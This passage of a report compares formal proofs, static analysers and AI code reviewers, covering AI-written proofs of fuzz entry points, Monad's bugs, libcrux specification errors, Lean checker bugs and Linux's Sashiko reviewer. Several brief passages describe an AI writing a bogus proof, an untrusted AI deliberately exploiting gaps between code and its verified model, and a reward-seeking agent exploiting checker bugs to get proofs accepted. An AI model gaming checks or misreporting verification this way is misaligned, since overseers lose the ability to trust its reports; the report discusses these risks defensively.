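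Other projects went faster. CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. EverCrypt, a cryptographic library described in Microsoft's *Project Everest*, also took about three person-years. Its developers wrote 107,000 lines of code and proof to produce 41,000 lines of C and assembly, a ratio of only 2.6 to 1.

Theorem's *lf-lean* gives a median of about 2,558 verified lines per person-year across the landmark projects. At that rate, a 100,000-line program would take about 39 person-years, and few people have the skills to do the work. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) suggests that developers also had little incentive to pay for proofs, because users bear the cost of bugs.

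### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem started from existing tests. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, continuously fuzzes open-source libraries through entry points. These are small programs that pass a string of bytes from the fuzzer to the library's functions.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned these tests into theorems about the compiled code and proved them in Rocq. Each theorem has the form:

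For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally.

A normal exit rules out a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

A fuzzer tries inputs one at a time, so it cannot establish that a property holds for inputs of every length. There are about 18 billion billion inputs of exactly eight bytes, and a fuzzer that ran a million per second would need more than 580,000 years for those alone. A proof can cover inputs of every length with one argument. For a loop that reads the input byte by byte, the prover might choose the invariant that the current position never passes the end of the input, then show that this holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it.

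If the code has a bug, the proof fails at that point. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes for a name, accepts any name of up to 64 bytes, and then writes a zero after the name to mark its end. The zero fits only if the name is shorter than 64 bytes, but the program has checked only that it is no longer than 64. The prover therefore cannot complete the proof for a name of exactly 64 bytes, which is the case that triggers the bug. A random test would find the bug only if it happened to try a name of that length.

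A proof can get stuck because the code has a bug or because the prover chose an invariant that is too weak. To find out which, a person or the model has to look for an input that makes the program fail. Anthropic reports that the project found bugs that had gone undetected for years, even though OSS-Fuzz already covered the libraries containing them.

Andrews and Zhang (*Formalizing CPython*, 2026) also found bugs by trying to prove properties of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Their agents translated its functions into Lean line by line, tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then wrote proofs about the translations. The work led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The proofs apply to the Lean translations and not directly to the C code, and the accepted work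 covers only 16% of CPython.

### What the 239 proofs cover

Claude proved the no-crash property for 239 entry points in the 123 libraries. The guarantee has these limits:

- It covers only the code that an entry point runs, so a library function that no test calls is outside it.
- The input must be smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The program runs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system.
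- The program has a single thread.
- The program may still give a wrong answer, provided it exits normally.

Because of the last two limits, the proofs do not cover most of the defects that are hardest to find by other means. They provide no evidence about races, such as the one between the two bank withdrawals, or about wrong answers that do not cause a crash.

Verifying compiled code means nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that a model of machine code is simpler than a model of a programming language. But the proof applies only to one particular compiled program. Anthropic and Theorem used musl, a fairly simple version of the standard C library, but they acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc instead.

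musl on RISC-V uses 14 instructions to compare two pieces of text, 4 of them jumps, while the version that glibc selected for the x86 processor in Leip's project has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Leip's team started in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October it had a proof covering the whole run of a program with glibc on x86. That proof is also limited to one thread and assumes one specific processor. Its theorem allows the program to crash during start-up, before the program's own code begins.

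All these proofs are very long. For cJSON, a small library that reads a common data format, 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof, or about 1,600 for each line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a total that works out at about 750,000 lines per entry point. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion, but Smith's lower figure is closer to the one for cJSON. Rocq checks these lines, so nobody has to read them.

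The line count is a poor measure of what the project achieved. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much stronger than proving that it does not crash. At the old median rate, one expert could have verified 391 lines in about eight weeks. More importantly, a team can now verify code in 123 libraries, most of which would never have had the funding for an expert.

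Agents have also proved stronger properties. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), agents verified libsignal, the reference implementation of the encrypted messaging protocol Signal, in machine code for ARM processors. One of the properties they proved was forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, which people have to trust are right. Reading them at 100 lines an hour would take one person 260 hours, which is a lot of work for one program, though later projects can reuse the processor rules.

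### Review and proof on the same code

Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, provides the clearest comparison of review and proof because it tried both on the same bugs. Monad is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. For speed, these computers agree on the order of transactions before running them, so they have to use a balance that is a few blocks old to judge whether a user can pay a transaction's fee. To make this safe, Monad reserves 10 units of its currency, MON, in each account for fees and cancels most transactions that would spend any of this reserve on something else.

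The team wanted to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs. As of June 2026, a single failure would have halted the whole chain. In July 2025, when agents were much worse at Rocq, people proved the property for a model of the design in four person-weeks. Category Labs thinks agents could now do more than 95% of that proof and cut the time to less than one week.

The C++ code had a concurrency bug despite the proof about the design. Monad runs transactions in parallel on provisional balances and checks afterwards that those balances were good enough. Suppose an account provisionally holds 20 MON and a transaction pays out 5, leaving 15. Monad then finds that an earlier transaction had reduced the starting balance to 12. Because 12 still covers the payment, Monad keeps the result and corrects the final balance to 7. But a balance of 7 cuts into the reserve, so Monad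 should have cancelled the payment.

The mistake arose because two features developed at the same time were incompatible. One of them relaxed the check on provisional balances, and its documentation did not make clear that the reserve check now had to request an exact balance. As a result, one computer on Monad's test network crashed. The others kept running because the bug appears only under some orderings of the parallel work. The team fixed it long before the main network launched.

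In June 2026, Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty code and the design document. Claude missed the bug in repeated trials, and the only C++ bug it reported was not real. The team then gave it a formal specification of the function, written in Rocq, and asked for a detailed proof sketch in ordinary mathematical language. Claude missed the bug again and wrote a bogus proof. It found the bug when the team asked it, in the same conversation, to search for a counterexample to the specification.

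Claude therefore needed a precise rule and a request to break it, but not a finished Rocq proof. Knowing the rule had also helped the model in Anthropic's test on logic bugs. The Monad trial does not separate the effect of the specification from that of the new request. Claude had also worked through the function once before it succeeded. And the team already knew about the bug when it ran the trial, although it considers the specification the obvious one for that function.

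Claude also missed a bug in Monad's storage code that the team found while proving the C++. The code needed 64 bytes from two neighbouring 32-byte arrays and read all of them through a pointer to the first array. The arrays sit side by side in memory, but the C++ standard does not let a program run past the end of one array into the next, and compilers assume that programs obey this rule. Category Labs gives the example of a short program that stores 123 in the second array, then overwrites it with 0 by writing past the end of the first. When optimised, the program returned 123 although the memory held 0.

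The compiler gave no warning about the short program. Claude was explicitly told to look for this kind of violation when it reviewed the storage code, but missed it. It did find a bug in another function, which the team had not tried to prove. This favours review, because a reviewer can look at a whole file, while a proof covers only the functions somebody has chosen.

Plain review also did well on some design documents. One early design let users change the size of their reserve after a delay. If a user raised it, Monad would for a while accept transactions that could not pay their fees. The team tried several models on this bug:

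| Model | Date | What the team asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | A proved design of its own, then a counterexample to the original | Found |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Review | Found |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Review | Missed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Rocq proof | Found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | Review | Missed, with false reports |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | Review, with an old proof of another design | Found |
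| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Review | Found |

Opus 4.8 found through review what Opus 4.6 had found only by attempting a proof. But newer models did not improve evenly. Opus 4.8 missed a fairly simple bug in the first version of the design, yet found a subtler one in the same document. The simple bug was that Monad checked only the sender's balance, although a transaction can also empty another account.

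Category Labs considers the sample too small for firm conclusions. It also cannot rule out that earlier proofs or discussions of the design bugs had entered the newer models' training data. That concern does not apply to the two C++ bugs, which nobody had discussed with Anthropic's models. However, the choice of bugs probably favours proof, because nearly all of them are ones that the team found by proving or that a proof would have caught. A fair comparison would also include bugs in code that had no specification.

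The team's own proofs are still incomplete. The proof about fees assumes seven properties of how transactions run, and the part of the check written in Rust has no proof yet. A separate proof shows that running transactions in parallel gives the same result as running them one at a time, so proofs can deal with concurrency. But that proof covers a simplified version of the code and none of the changes made since February 2025. The figures for finished projects leave out the recurring work of keeping proofs up to date.

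Computing time matters too. Category Labs finds that agents often need days to complete a proof and can spend days trying to prove something false. Its engineers therefore write the specification first and ask for counterexamples, then fix the design and ask again before starting the proof.

### Where people still guide the work

The estimated savings in human time vary widely:

| Work | With AI | Without AI |
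|---|---|---|
| Translating a textbook's 1,276 statements, with proofs of equivalence (Theorem) | About 15 hours of human work | Estimated 2.75 person-years |
| Proving one step of a compiler correct, 7,800 lines (zoep) | About four days | Several months for a comparable proof |
| Verifying a safety checker for the language Move, 39,000 lines (Ilya Sergey) | 27 working days | Estimated 5–6 months |

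Theorem's saving is by far the largest, partly because people had little to specify. Its agents translated the statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq to Lean. Each translation needed a proof that it was equivalent to the original, so the original text served as the specification. People had to define only once what counts as a faithful translation, and software then produced the theorem to prove for each of the 1,276 statements.

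Under a common mathematical notion of equivalence, any two true statements are equivalent, so an agent could have translated "my C++ compiler is correct" as "true". Theorem's definition therefore also required the parts of the two statements to correspond.

The agents completed 1,237 statements (97%) on their own. Of the other 39, six were very difficult, and people solved them by hand in about 15 hours. The agents then finished the remaining 33, which depended on those six. Dividing up the work was also important, because an agent never succeeded when it had to translate a statement along with more than nine of its dependencies. Theorem instead gave agents dependencies that other runs had already translated and verified.

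Theorem calculates a speed-up of about 350 times by comparing the 15 hours with an estimate of how long people would have taken. The figure leaves out the work of building the system that generates the specifications. Theorem argues that the same approach would suit optimisation and restructuring, where the new code should behave like the old. It would help less with a new program, which has no earlier version to serve as a specification.

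The compiler proof also had a model to follow, an earlier proof about a related step, and zoep asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use the same technique. zoep wrote none of the proof code, but chose which part to do next and explained the reasoning in ordinary language when the agent got stuck. Sergey's project needed more new ideas, and its estimated saving was only about four- or fivefold. According to the developers of Lean (2026), Claude handled repairs and routine cases, while new proof strategies still needed human insight. The reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

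*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an earlier account by a researcher at the verification company Galois, describes how he used Claude Code in 2025 to formalise a 2009 paper on concurrent programs that he had co-written. He assigned the agent one stage at a time, and it corrected many of its own mistakes by reading Lean's error messages. The more serious mistakes were conceptual and caused no errors. The agent wrote its misunderstanding of the subject into code comments and later relied on those comments as if they were true.

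These mistakes were rare, but untangling them took so long that the researcher thinks he would have been faster working by hand. He was about halfway through the plan, with 2,535 lines of Lean. Models have improved a great deal since then, as the later projects show, but better proving does not remove the other difficulty he describes, which is checking the definitions. These made up more than 60% of his Lean code, and somebody would have to audit them by reading because Lean could not check whether they matched the ideas in the paper.

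In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise argue that cheaper proofs have moved the bottleneck to specifications, models and assumptions. Category Labs advises engineers to learn enough Rocq or Lean to judge whether a theorem states the right thing. That takes much less training than writing the proof, but it still requires understanding what the software is for.

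## How do static analysers and formal proofs fail?

Static analysers fail mainly because they raise more warnings than people can check, and most also deliberately ignore parts of a programming language. The documented failures of machine-checked proofs come from specifications that misstate what people wanted, code or hardware that differs from the model, and occasionally the proof checker. The reasoning inside the proof is rarely wrong.

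### How many warnings are false?

CodeQL's 3% precision on the 265 known defects was probably an underestimate, but studies in which people judged each warning also found that most were wrong.

Suture, a research analyser that follows untrusted data through the Linux kernel, has a false alarm rate of about 90% before anyone filters its output, according to *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel* by Li, Zhang and colleagues. One of its rules flags arithmetic on any number that an attacker can influence, because the result might overflow. In the kernel, overflow is often harmless. For example, the kernel's clock is a counter that programmers expect to wrap round to zero, and they compare times in a way that allows for it. In other cases the program checks the number first, but in a distant function, and the analyser does not take the check into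 account.

Companies see similar rates with tools they build for themselves. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 433 warnings from the analyser that the Chinese company Tencent developed for its own code. Tencent's reviewers judged 328 of them (76%) false. The sample excludes warnings about outdated code or code with missing context, so the rate for all warnings may differ somewhat. The paper also cites earlier work in which more than 95% of open-source analysers' null-pointer warnings on large projects such as Linux were false.

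The share of warnings that are false depends heavily on the rule. In *Flaw And Order*, a conference talk on CodeQL, Kosman reports that a rule about copying memory without regard to the size of the destination gave 189 warnings, of which 2 were real problems. Another rule, about reading text without a length limit, gave 84 warnings, of which 35 were real problems. Kosman first used a language model to discard some warnings, so both counts of real problems may be too low.

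Kosman also ran CodeQL on four well-known projects and got 46,589 warnings for FFmpeg, 36,361 for the Linux kernel, 6,409 for the database Redis and 929 for the download tool curl. At three minutes per warning, the total comes to

90,288 × 3 minutes = 270,864 minutes ≈ 4,514 hours

Three minutes per warning is optimistic. Tencent's developers needed 10 to 20 minutes, and a second person checked each warning that the first had judged to be a false alarm.

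| Minutes per warning | Hours for 90,288 warnings | Years of work, at 1,800 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,514 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 15,048 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 30,096 | 16.7 |

A team that keeps its verdicts does most of this work only once, since later scans add only warnings about new code. But few teams would spend even 2.5 years reviewing the first scan's warnings.

### Why an unread warning is a missed defect

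Suppose a program has 100 defects and an analyser raises 800 warnings, 80 of them correct. Its recall is 80%. If the team has time to read 200 warnings and cannot tell which are likely to be correct, it will see about 20 of the defects. If reviewers then wrongly dismiss one correct warning in five, the team will fix 16. The other 84 defects remain in the program, although the analyser reported 64 of them.

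Both kinds of loss happen in practice. Kosman quotes a practitioner who would have accepted 100 false positives if there had been real problems among them, but whose team "went back to manual reviews". Li, Zhang and colleagues found four real kernel bugs that Suture had reported and that people had dismissed when they checked its output. Some real bugs are easy to dismiss because the code seems to contain a safeguard, as in this simplified case:

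```
if (strict && n > SIZE) { n = SIZE; }
```

The line limits `n` to the size of an array, but only when the `strict` setting is on. A tired reviewer who sees the limit may conclude that the warning is false. Language models can also filter warnings, but they are prone to the same mistake.

### Deliberate gaps in the analysis

Some defects never produce a warning, because most analysers in everyday use are deliberately unsound. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015) argues that virtually every analyser for whole, realistic programs ignores some language features on purpose. Suppose a program reads the name of a function from a settings file and then calls that function. A sound analyser has to assume that almost any function might run at that point, which could make its later results too vague to be useful. A typical analyser ignores the call instead.

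Livshits and colleagues called such tools "soundy", meaning that they handle most language features soundly and leave out a few. They accepted the compromise but wanted tool makers to publish a list of the omissions. A report with no warnings guarantees very little without that list, which lets a reviewer search the program for the omitted features and check them by hand.

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a cruder shortcut, which is to drop any path on which the program checks the untrusted value, whether or not the check works. A tool that did this would not warn about the `strict` example. Shortcuts like this help explain how an analyser can raise many false alarms and still miss most defects, as CodeQL did on the 265 known ones.

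### What happened when people attacked verified software

Formal proofs have held up much better under testing. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. They found bugs in every compiler, including CompCert, but CompCert's were outside its proved parts. In about six years of processor time, they found no case where its proved optimisations produced wrong code. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, none in the proved protocols, and most occurred where verified code interacted with unverified code.

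A test from April 2026 had a similar result on code written by AI. Ten agents had written lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved parts of it correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes removing the theorems and documentation, so that the code did not look verified, and asking a Claude agent to break it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and made nearly 106 million attempts. It found no memory errors in the verified code, partly because Lean prevents most memory errors even in code without proofs.

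The agent did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, for which nobody had written a theorem. It reads a size from the file and tries to reserve that much memory, so a small file with a false size in it can crash the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requests an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If that size is close to the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps round to a small number and the runtime reserves far too little memory. The proofs relied on the runtime being correct.

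### A specification with the wrong formula

The best-documented recent failures come from libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen. One part of libcrux implements ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits, and the receiver expands a compressed number y with the formula

⌊(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

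The brackets mean rounding down, so adding half the divisor first rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) shows that libcrux's formal specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right constant for compression but not for expansion.

| d | y | Standard and code | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
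| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The program was correct, but its specification contained a wrong definition. The two give different results, so any attempt to prove that they agree would have failed and exposed the error. The error survived from August 2024 to February 2026 because the project's build accepted that step without a proof. Symbolic Software is therefore mistaken in this case when it argues that finishing every proof would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition.

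A wrong specification is more dangerous when the code contains the same mistake, because the proof then succeeds. This has happened in HACL*, an older verified library whose code libcrux partly reuses. Bhargavan (2026) recalls in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs.

### A proof that never ran

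Symbolic Software also found a false statement among libcrux's proofs. One function reads 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, but according to a lemma about it, each result fits in a single bit. A developer had apparently copied the lemma from the function for 1-bit numbers and forgotten to change the bound. The proof tool would have rejected the lemma, but the build skipped the full check for modules listed as slow, including this one. Cryspen still listed the module as fully verified on its status page.

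Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, writes that every change to the company's repositories must pass verification again before it is merged. Symbolic Software searched the libcrux repository and found no automated build that turned on the full check for slow modules. Symbolic Software's evidence is more specific because the company quotes the build settings. The two companies were in an open dispute, and Symbolic Software sells security reviews, but anyone can confirm the errors with arithmetic.

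This failure is easy to prevent, because a project can run every proof automatically and publish the result. An overseer who receives "verified" code from an AI agent should rerun the proofs to avoid the same failure, and should also search them for steps that the agent marked to be accepted without proof.

### A proof about something other than the program

A program can have a bug even when a model of it has been proved correct, as happened with Monad's C++ code. Using a tool to translate the code into a model reduces this risk but does not remove it. Cryspen writes libcrux in Rust, and a tool called hax translates the code into F*, the language Cryspen uses for its proofs. For *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) wrote five programs that pass their tests and that hax translates without a warning, although each has a security flaw. In some of them, the translation behaves differently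 from the Rust code, so a proof about the translation does not apply to the program that people run.

Kobeissi built these examples deliberately, so they do not show how often such differences occur by accident. They are more worrying if an AI system that people do not fully trust writes the code, because the system could look for such differences on purpose. Proofs about compiled code, such as those for the 123 libraries, avoid the translation step.

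### False assumptions about hardware and compilers

Every proof about a program relies on rules, written by people, for what each instruction does. libcrux has a fast version for Intel processors that uses AVX2, a set of instructions that work on several numbers at once. *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reports that an error in the formal description of these instructions made some of the project's axioms false. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) traces the error to a wrong rule for multiplication.

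A false axiom about one instruction can also make proofs that don't involve that instruction unreliable. If the rules implied that 2 × 3 = 7, ordinary arithmetic would give 6 = 7, a contradiction from which standard logic lets a prover derive any statement. Even a checker with no errors would then accept a proof that a faulty program was correct.

Compilers can also break an assumption that was true of the source code. Cryptographic programmers try to make a program's running time independent of its secrets, since an attacker may be able to measure it. One way is to avoid if-statements that depend on secret data. The cryptography company PQShield found that versions 15 to 18 of the compiler Clang, at several common settings, turned code written this way back into a branch because that was usually faster. The program still computed the right answer, so a proof about its answers would remain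 valid even though its timing gave away information.

### Defects in proof checkers

Proof checkers can also have bugs. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that let the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who found the bug using the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for another bug.

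The second bug came to light through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, an open problem, is that a simple rule eventually brings every positive whole number down to 1. According to the Lean project's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel dropped part of a definition before checking it, so it missed an error in that part. Lean's usual front end would have caught the error, but a program can send a definition to the kernel directly.

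The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean. nanoda examined the part that the kernel had dropped, but an unrelated bug led it to accept the error. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Multiplying two checkers' error rates does not give the risk when somebody searches for a proof that both will accept. For false proofs not chosen that way, only one in a million would get past both if each checker missed one in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent.

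Other cases followed in August and September:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) records a bug in Rocq. A user can turn off one of the logical checks inside a module, and the kernel left it off after the module ended.
- Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a faulty function for cutting up text. The fault was outside the kernel.

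When a verification tool relies on an automatic solver, its results also depend on the solver being correct. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a solver that verification tools use for some cryptographic programs. The bug could have invalidated those tools' results.

A person is very unlikely to trigger either of the Lean kernel bugs by accident, because both require an unusual program to construct the proof. But an AI agent rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof might find such a bug while searching for anything that works. Lean's developers recommend a separate checking procedure for possibly dishonest proofs. It blocked the first kernel bug but not the second.

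### Specifications that a useless program can meet

A proof can also be valid, with every assumption true, and still guarantee almost nothing. One of the main theorems about lean-zip states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. lean-zip has other theorems and does compress data, but someone who read only this theorem could not tell whether it makes data any smaller.

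Trying to prove code correct is a poor way to find faults in its specification. In the benchmark with 80 faulty specifications, Claude Code's attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faults. Sosso and colleagues found that these attempts were more likely to miss a fault when it made the specification weaker. Comparing two separately written specifications exposed most of the faults. That comparison can also fail, because the benchmark counted two specifications as equivalent if no program could satisfy either.

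### Can people inspect the places where proofs fail?

Defenders of formal verification reply that these failures occur in places people can identify in advance and inspect. The evidence mostly supports them. Of the 13 vulnerabilities that Kobeissi lists in Cryspen's libraries, nine were in code without proofs and four were in specifications and proofs. According to Bhargavan, HACL* has about 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting C. Reviewers who trust the proofs can concentrate on those 1,800 lines, the specifications and the tools.

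That works only if a project describes the boundary accurately. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found that both had the same types of failure, but that the projects differed greatly in how well they documented what they had proved and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

A short specification can be as easy to get wrong as the code it describes. Defenders point out that a specification is usually shorter than the code, but this did not help much with ML-KEM, where the faulty specification was one line of arithmetic and the corresponding code was three.

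The specification for concurrent code can be very short. The bank's might require that simultaneous withdrawals leave the same balance as the same withdrawals made one at a time. But a program that deadlocks never produces a wrong balance, so the specification also has to require that every withdrawal eventually finishes. Proving that usually requires assuming that the operating system keeps giving each thread a turn.

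The model of the machine is harder to get right as well. Suppose x and y both start at 0 and two threads run these steps:

| Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|
| writes 1 to x | writes 1 to y |
| reads y | reads x |

In every interleaving, the last step is a read that comes after both writes, so at least one thread reads 1. On an ordinary x86 processor, however, both can read 0, because each core may briefly hold back its own write from the other. A proof that considered only interleavings would therefore reach a false conclusion about real hardware. Researchers have written precise models of this behaviour that many projects can share, so the defenders' reply still holds here. But inspecting such a model takes much more expertise than reading the rule about the bank balance.

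Security is harder to specify, because a specification has to cover everything an attacker might do or observe. Symbolic Software found that hpke-rs, another Cryspen library, gave each encrypted message a number from a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returned to zero and the numbers repeated, which can let an attacker forge messages. A theorem that each call encrypts its message correctly would still hold, so the specification would need a separate rule that no number is ever used twice with the same key.

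A specification also needs a separate rule for timing, and a reader who checks every line may not notice that the rule is missing. Bhargavan acknowledges that Cryspen does not prove that the compiled version of libcrux resists timing attacks and similar leaks, and asks anyone seriously concerned about these to contact the company before using libcrux.

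## How do AI reviewers fail?

AI reviewers miss defects, reject correct code and exaggerate the severity of problems, and they produce findings faster than people can check them. In the best-documented deployment, an AI reviewer found just over half of 1,000 bugs that human reviewers had let into the Linux kernel. Adding a second AI reviewer helps less than it would if the two made independent mistakes, because language models tend to make the same ones.

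### A reviewer for every Linux patch

In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) announced an agent that reviews every patch, or proposed change, sent to the main kernel mailing list. Google, his employer, pays for the computing. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* describes a review in 11 stages. The first seven each cover one aspect of the patch, such as memory use or the locking between threads. The other four merge the findings, try to remove false ones, estimate severity and write the email to the patch's author.

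Sashiko's developers tested it on the bugs fixed by the 1,000 latest kernel commits that were marked as correcting an earlier mistake. Using the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of them. All of these bugs had passed human review, and the Linux Foundation suggests that this puts the tool "in some sense" above human level.

The test can't show that, because it has the same bias as benchmarks of publicly known vulnerabilities. Bugs that human reviewers caught never reached the kernel, so the test excludes them. Human reviewers therefore score zero however good they are, and nobody knows how many of the excluded bugs Sashiko would have caught. The figure is still useful as an estimate of what Sashiko adds to human review, though it may be a little high because the test also excludes bugs that nobody has found yet, which are probably harder to catch.

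### How many of its comments are wrong?

The Linux Foundation puts Sashiko's false positive rate "well within 20%", based on limited manual checks, and considers most of those cases a grey area. Maintainers' own estimates differ widely. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained that 80–90% of Sashiko's findings were false positives. Another maintainer, Guenter Roeck, replied that 80–90% of the findings he had seen were correct, and that he trusted Sashiko significantly more than human reviews.

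Both gave rough impressions, and both could be right about their own parts of the kernel. A Sashiko developer said in a reply to the March announcement that a colleague had improved the instructions for several parts by going through people's responses by hand, and that the remaining parts still needed this work.

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. bexelbie (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, describes a dispute over the kernel's memory management code. Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko's reviews mandatory there, pointed to a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was the rate per review, not per comment. The reviews that bexelbie analysed had a little over two findings each. If a review has two comments and each is right with an independent probability p, a 60% chance that at least one is right means

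1 − (1 − p)² = 0.6, so p ≈ 0.37

By that estimate, nearly two thirds of the comments would be wrong even though most reviews contain something useful.

A correct comment can also be unwelcome. About 19% of the reviews that bexelbie analysed reported bugs that were already in the surrounding code, so the author of a small patch had to deal with somebody else's mistake. These disputes have not ended AI review of the Linux kernel. Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, quotes the kernel's creator calling AI a tool and "clearly a useful one".

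### Approving wrong code and rejecting correct code

The code in Sashiko's test was presumably written mostly by people. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested reviewers on patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 patches had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the project and run their own tests. An effort setting controlled how much work they did before giving a verdict.

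| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort (of 55) | Wrong patches accepted at high effort (of 55) | Correct patches rejected at high effort (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 (67%) | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 (65%) | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 (78%) | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) |

In the benchmark's public results for Django, about 167 of every 1,000 patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. On these figures, Opus at high effort would approve about 76 of the wrong patches and 785 of the 833 correct ones, so the share of wrong patches would fall from 16.7% to 8.8% among those approved. That is a worthwhile reduction, but an AI reviewer that finds no errors hasn't proved anything about the code, whereas a sound analyser that reports none has proved that the code is free of the kinds of error it checks for.

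The acceptance rates may overstate the reviewers' failures. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. It clearly required that behaviour for only 6, and the reviewers did better on those. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses AI review to decide which code to let through, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate the failures.

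In other tests, models made the opposite mistake and rejected correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises *RTLReview-Bench*, which tested twelve current models on matching pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models often judge that correct code fails its requirements.

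Errors in the Django patches were probably harder to find because the patches had already passed one set of tests, which removes the obvious mistakes. Code written by an agent that runs the tests before submitting will usually have been screened in the same way. I would therefore give the Django result more weight than the low miss rates on hardware when considering how to oversee such code.

A reviewer can also be misled by the material it reads, which matters most when the code's author wants a defect to get through.

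### Confident explanations and changing answers

An AI reviewer usually gives a reason for its verdict, and the reason can be convincing even when the verdict is wrong. Claude's bogus proof about Monad's code was an extreme case. In the Django study, the reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times across all settings, and in most of those cases they objected to behaviour that the project's official fix shares. Claude models classified the rejections, and no person checked the classifications.

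Opus accepted wrong patches more often when it seemed to remember the official fix. Shen and colleagues had a model flag the reviews in which Opus appeared to rely on this memory. Opus accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches (71%) in those reviews and 54 of 117 (46%) in the others. It may have recognised the general approach and missed how the patch differed from the official fix, but the flagged patches may also have been harder to judge.

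The same reviewer can also give different answers about the same code. The Linux Foundation warns that Sashiko may find a bug in one run and miss it in the next. Similarly, o3 found one kernel vulnerability in only 8 of 100 runs. But when Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches a second time at high effort, it never changed its verdict. With only 20 patches, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%.

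If an AI reviewer's answers vary between runs, one clean review is weaker evidence than it seems. Running the review again will not correct a mistake that the reviewer makes every time.

### Overstated severity

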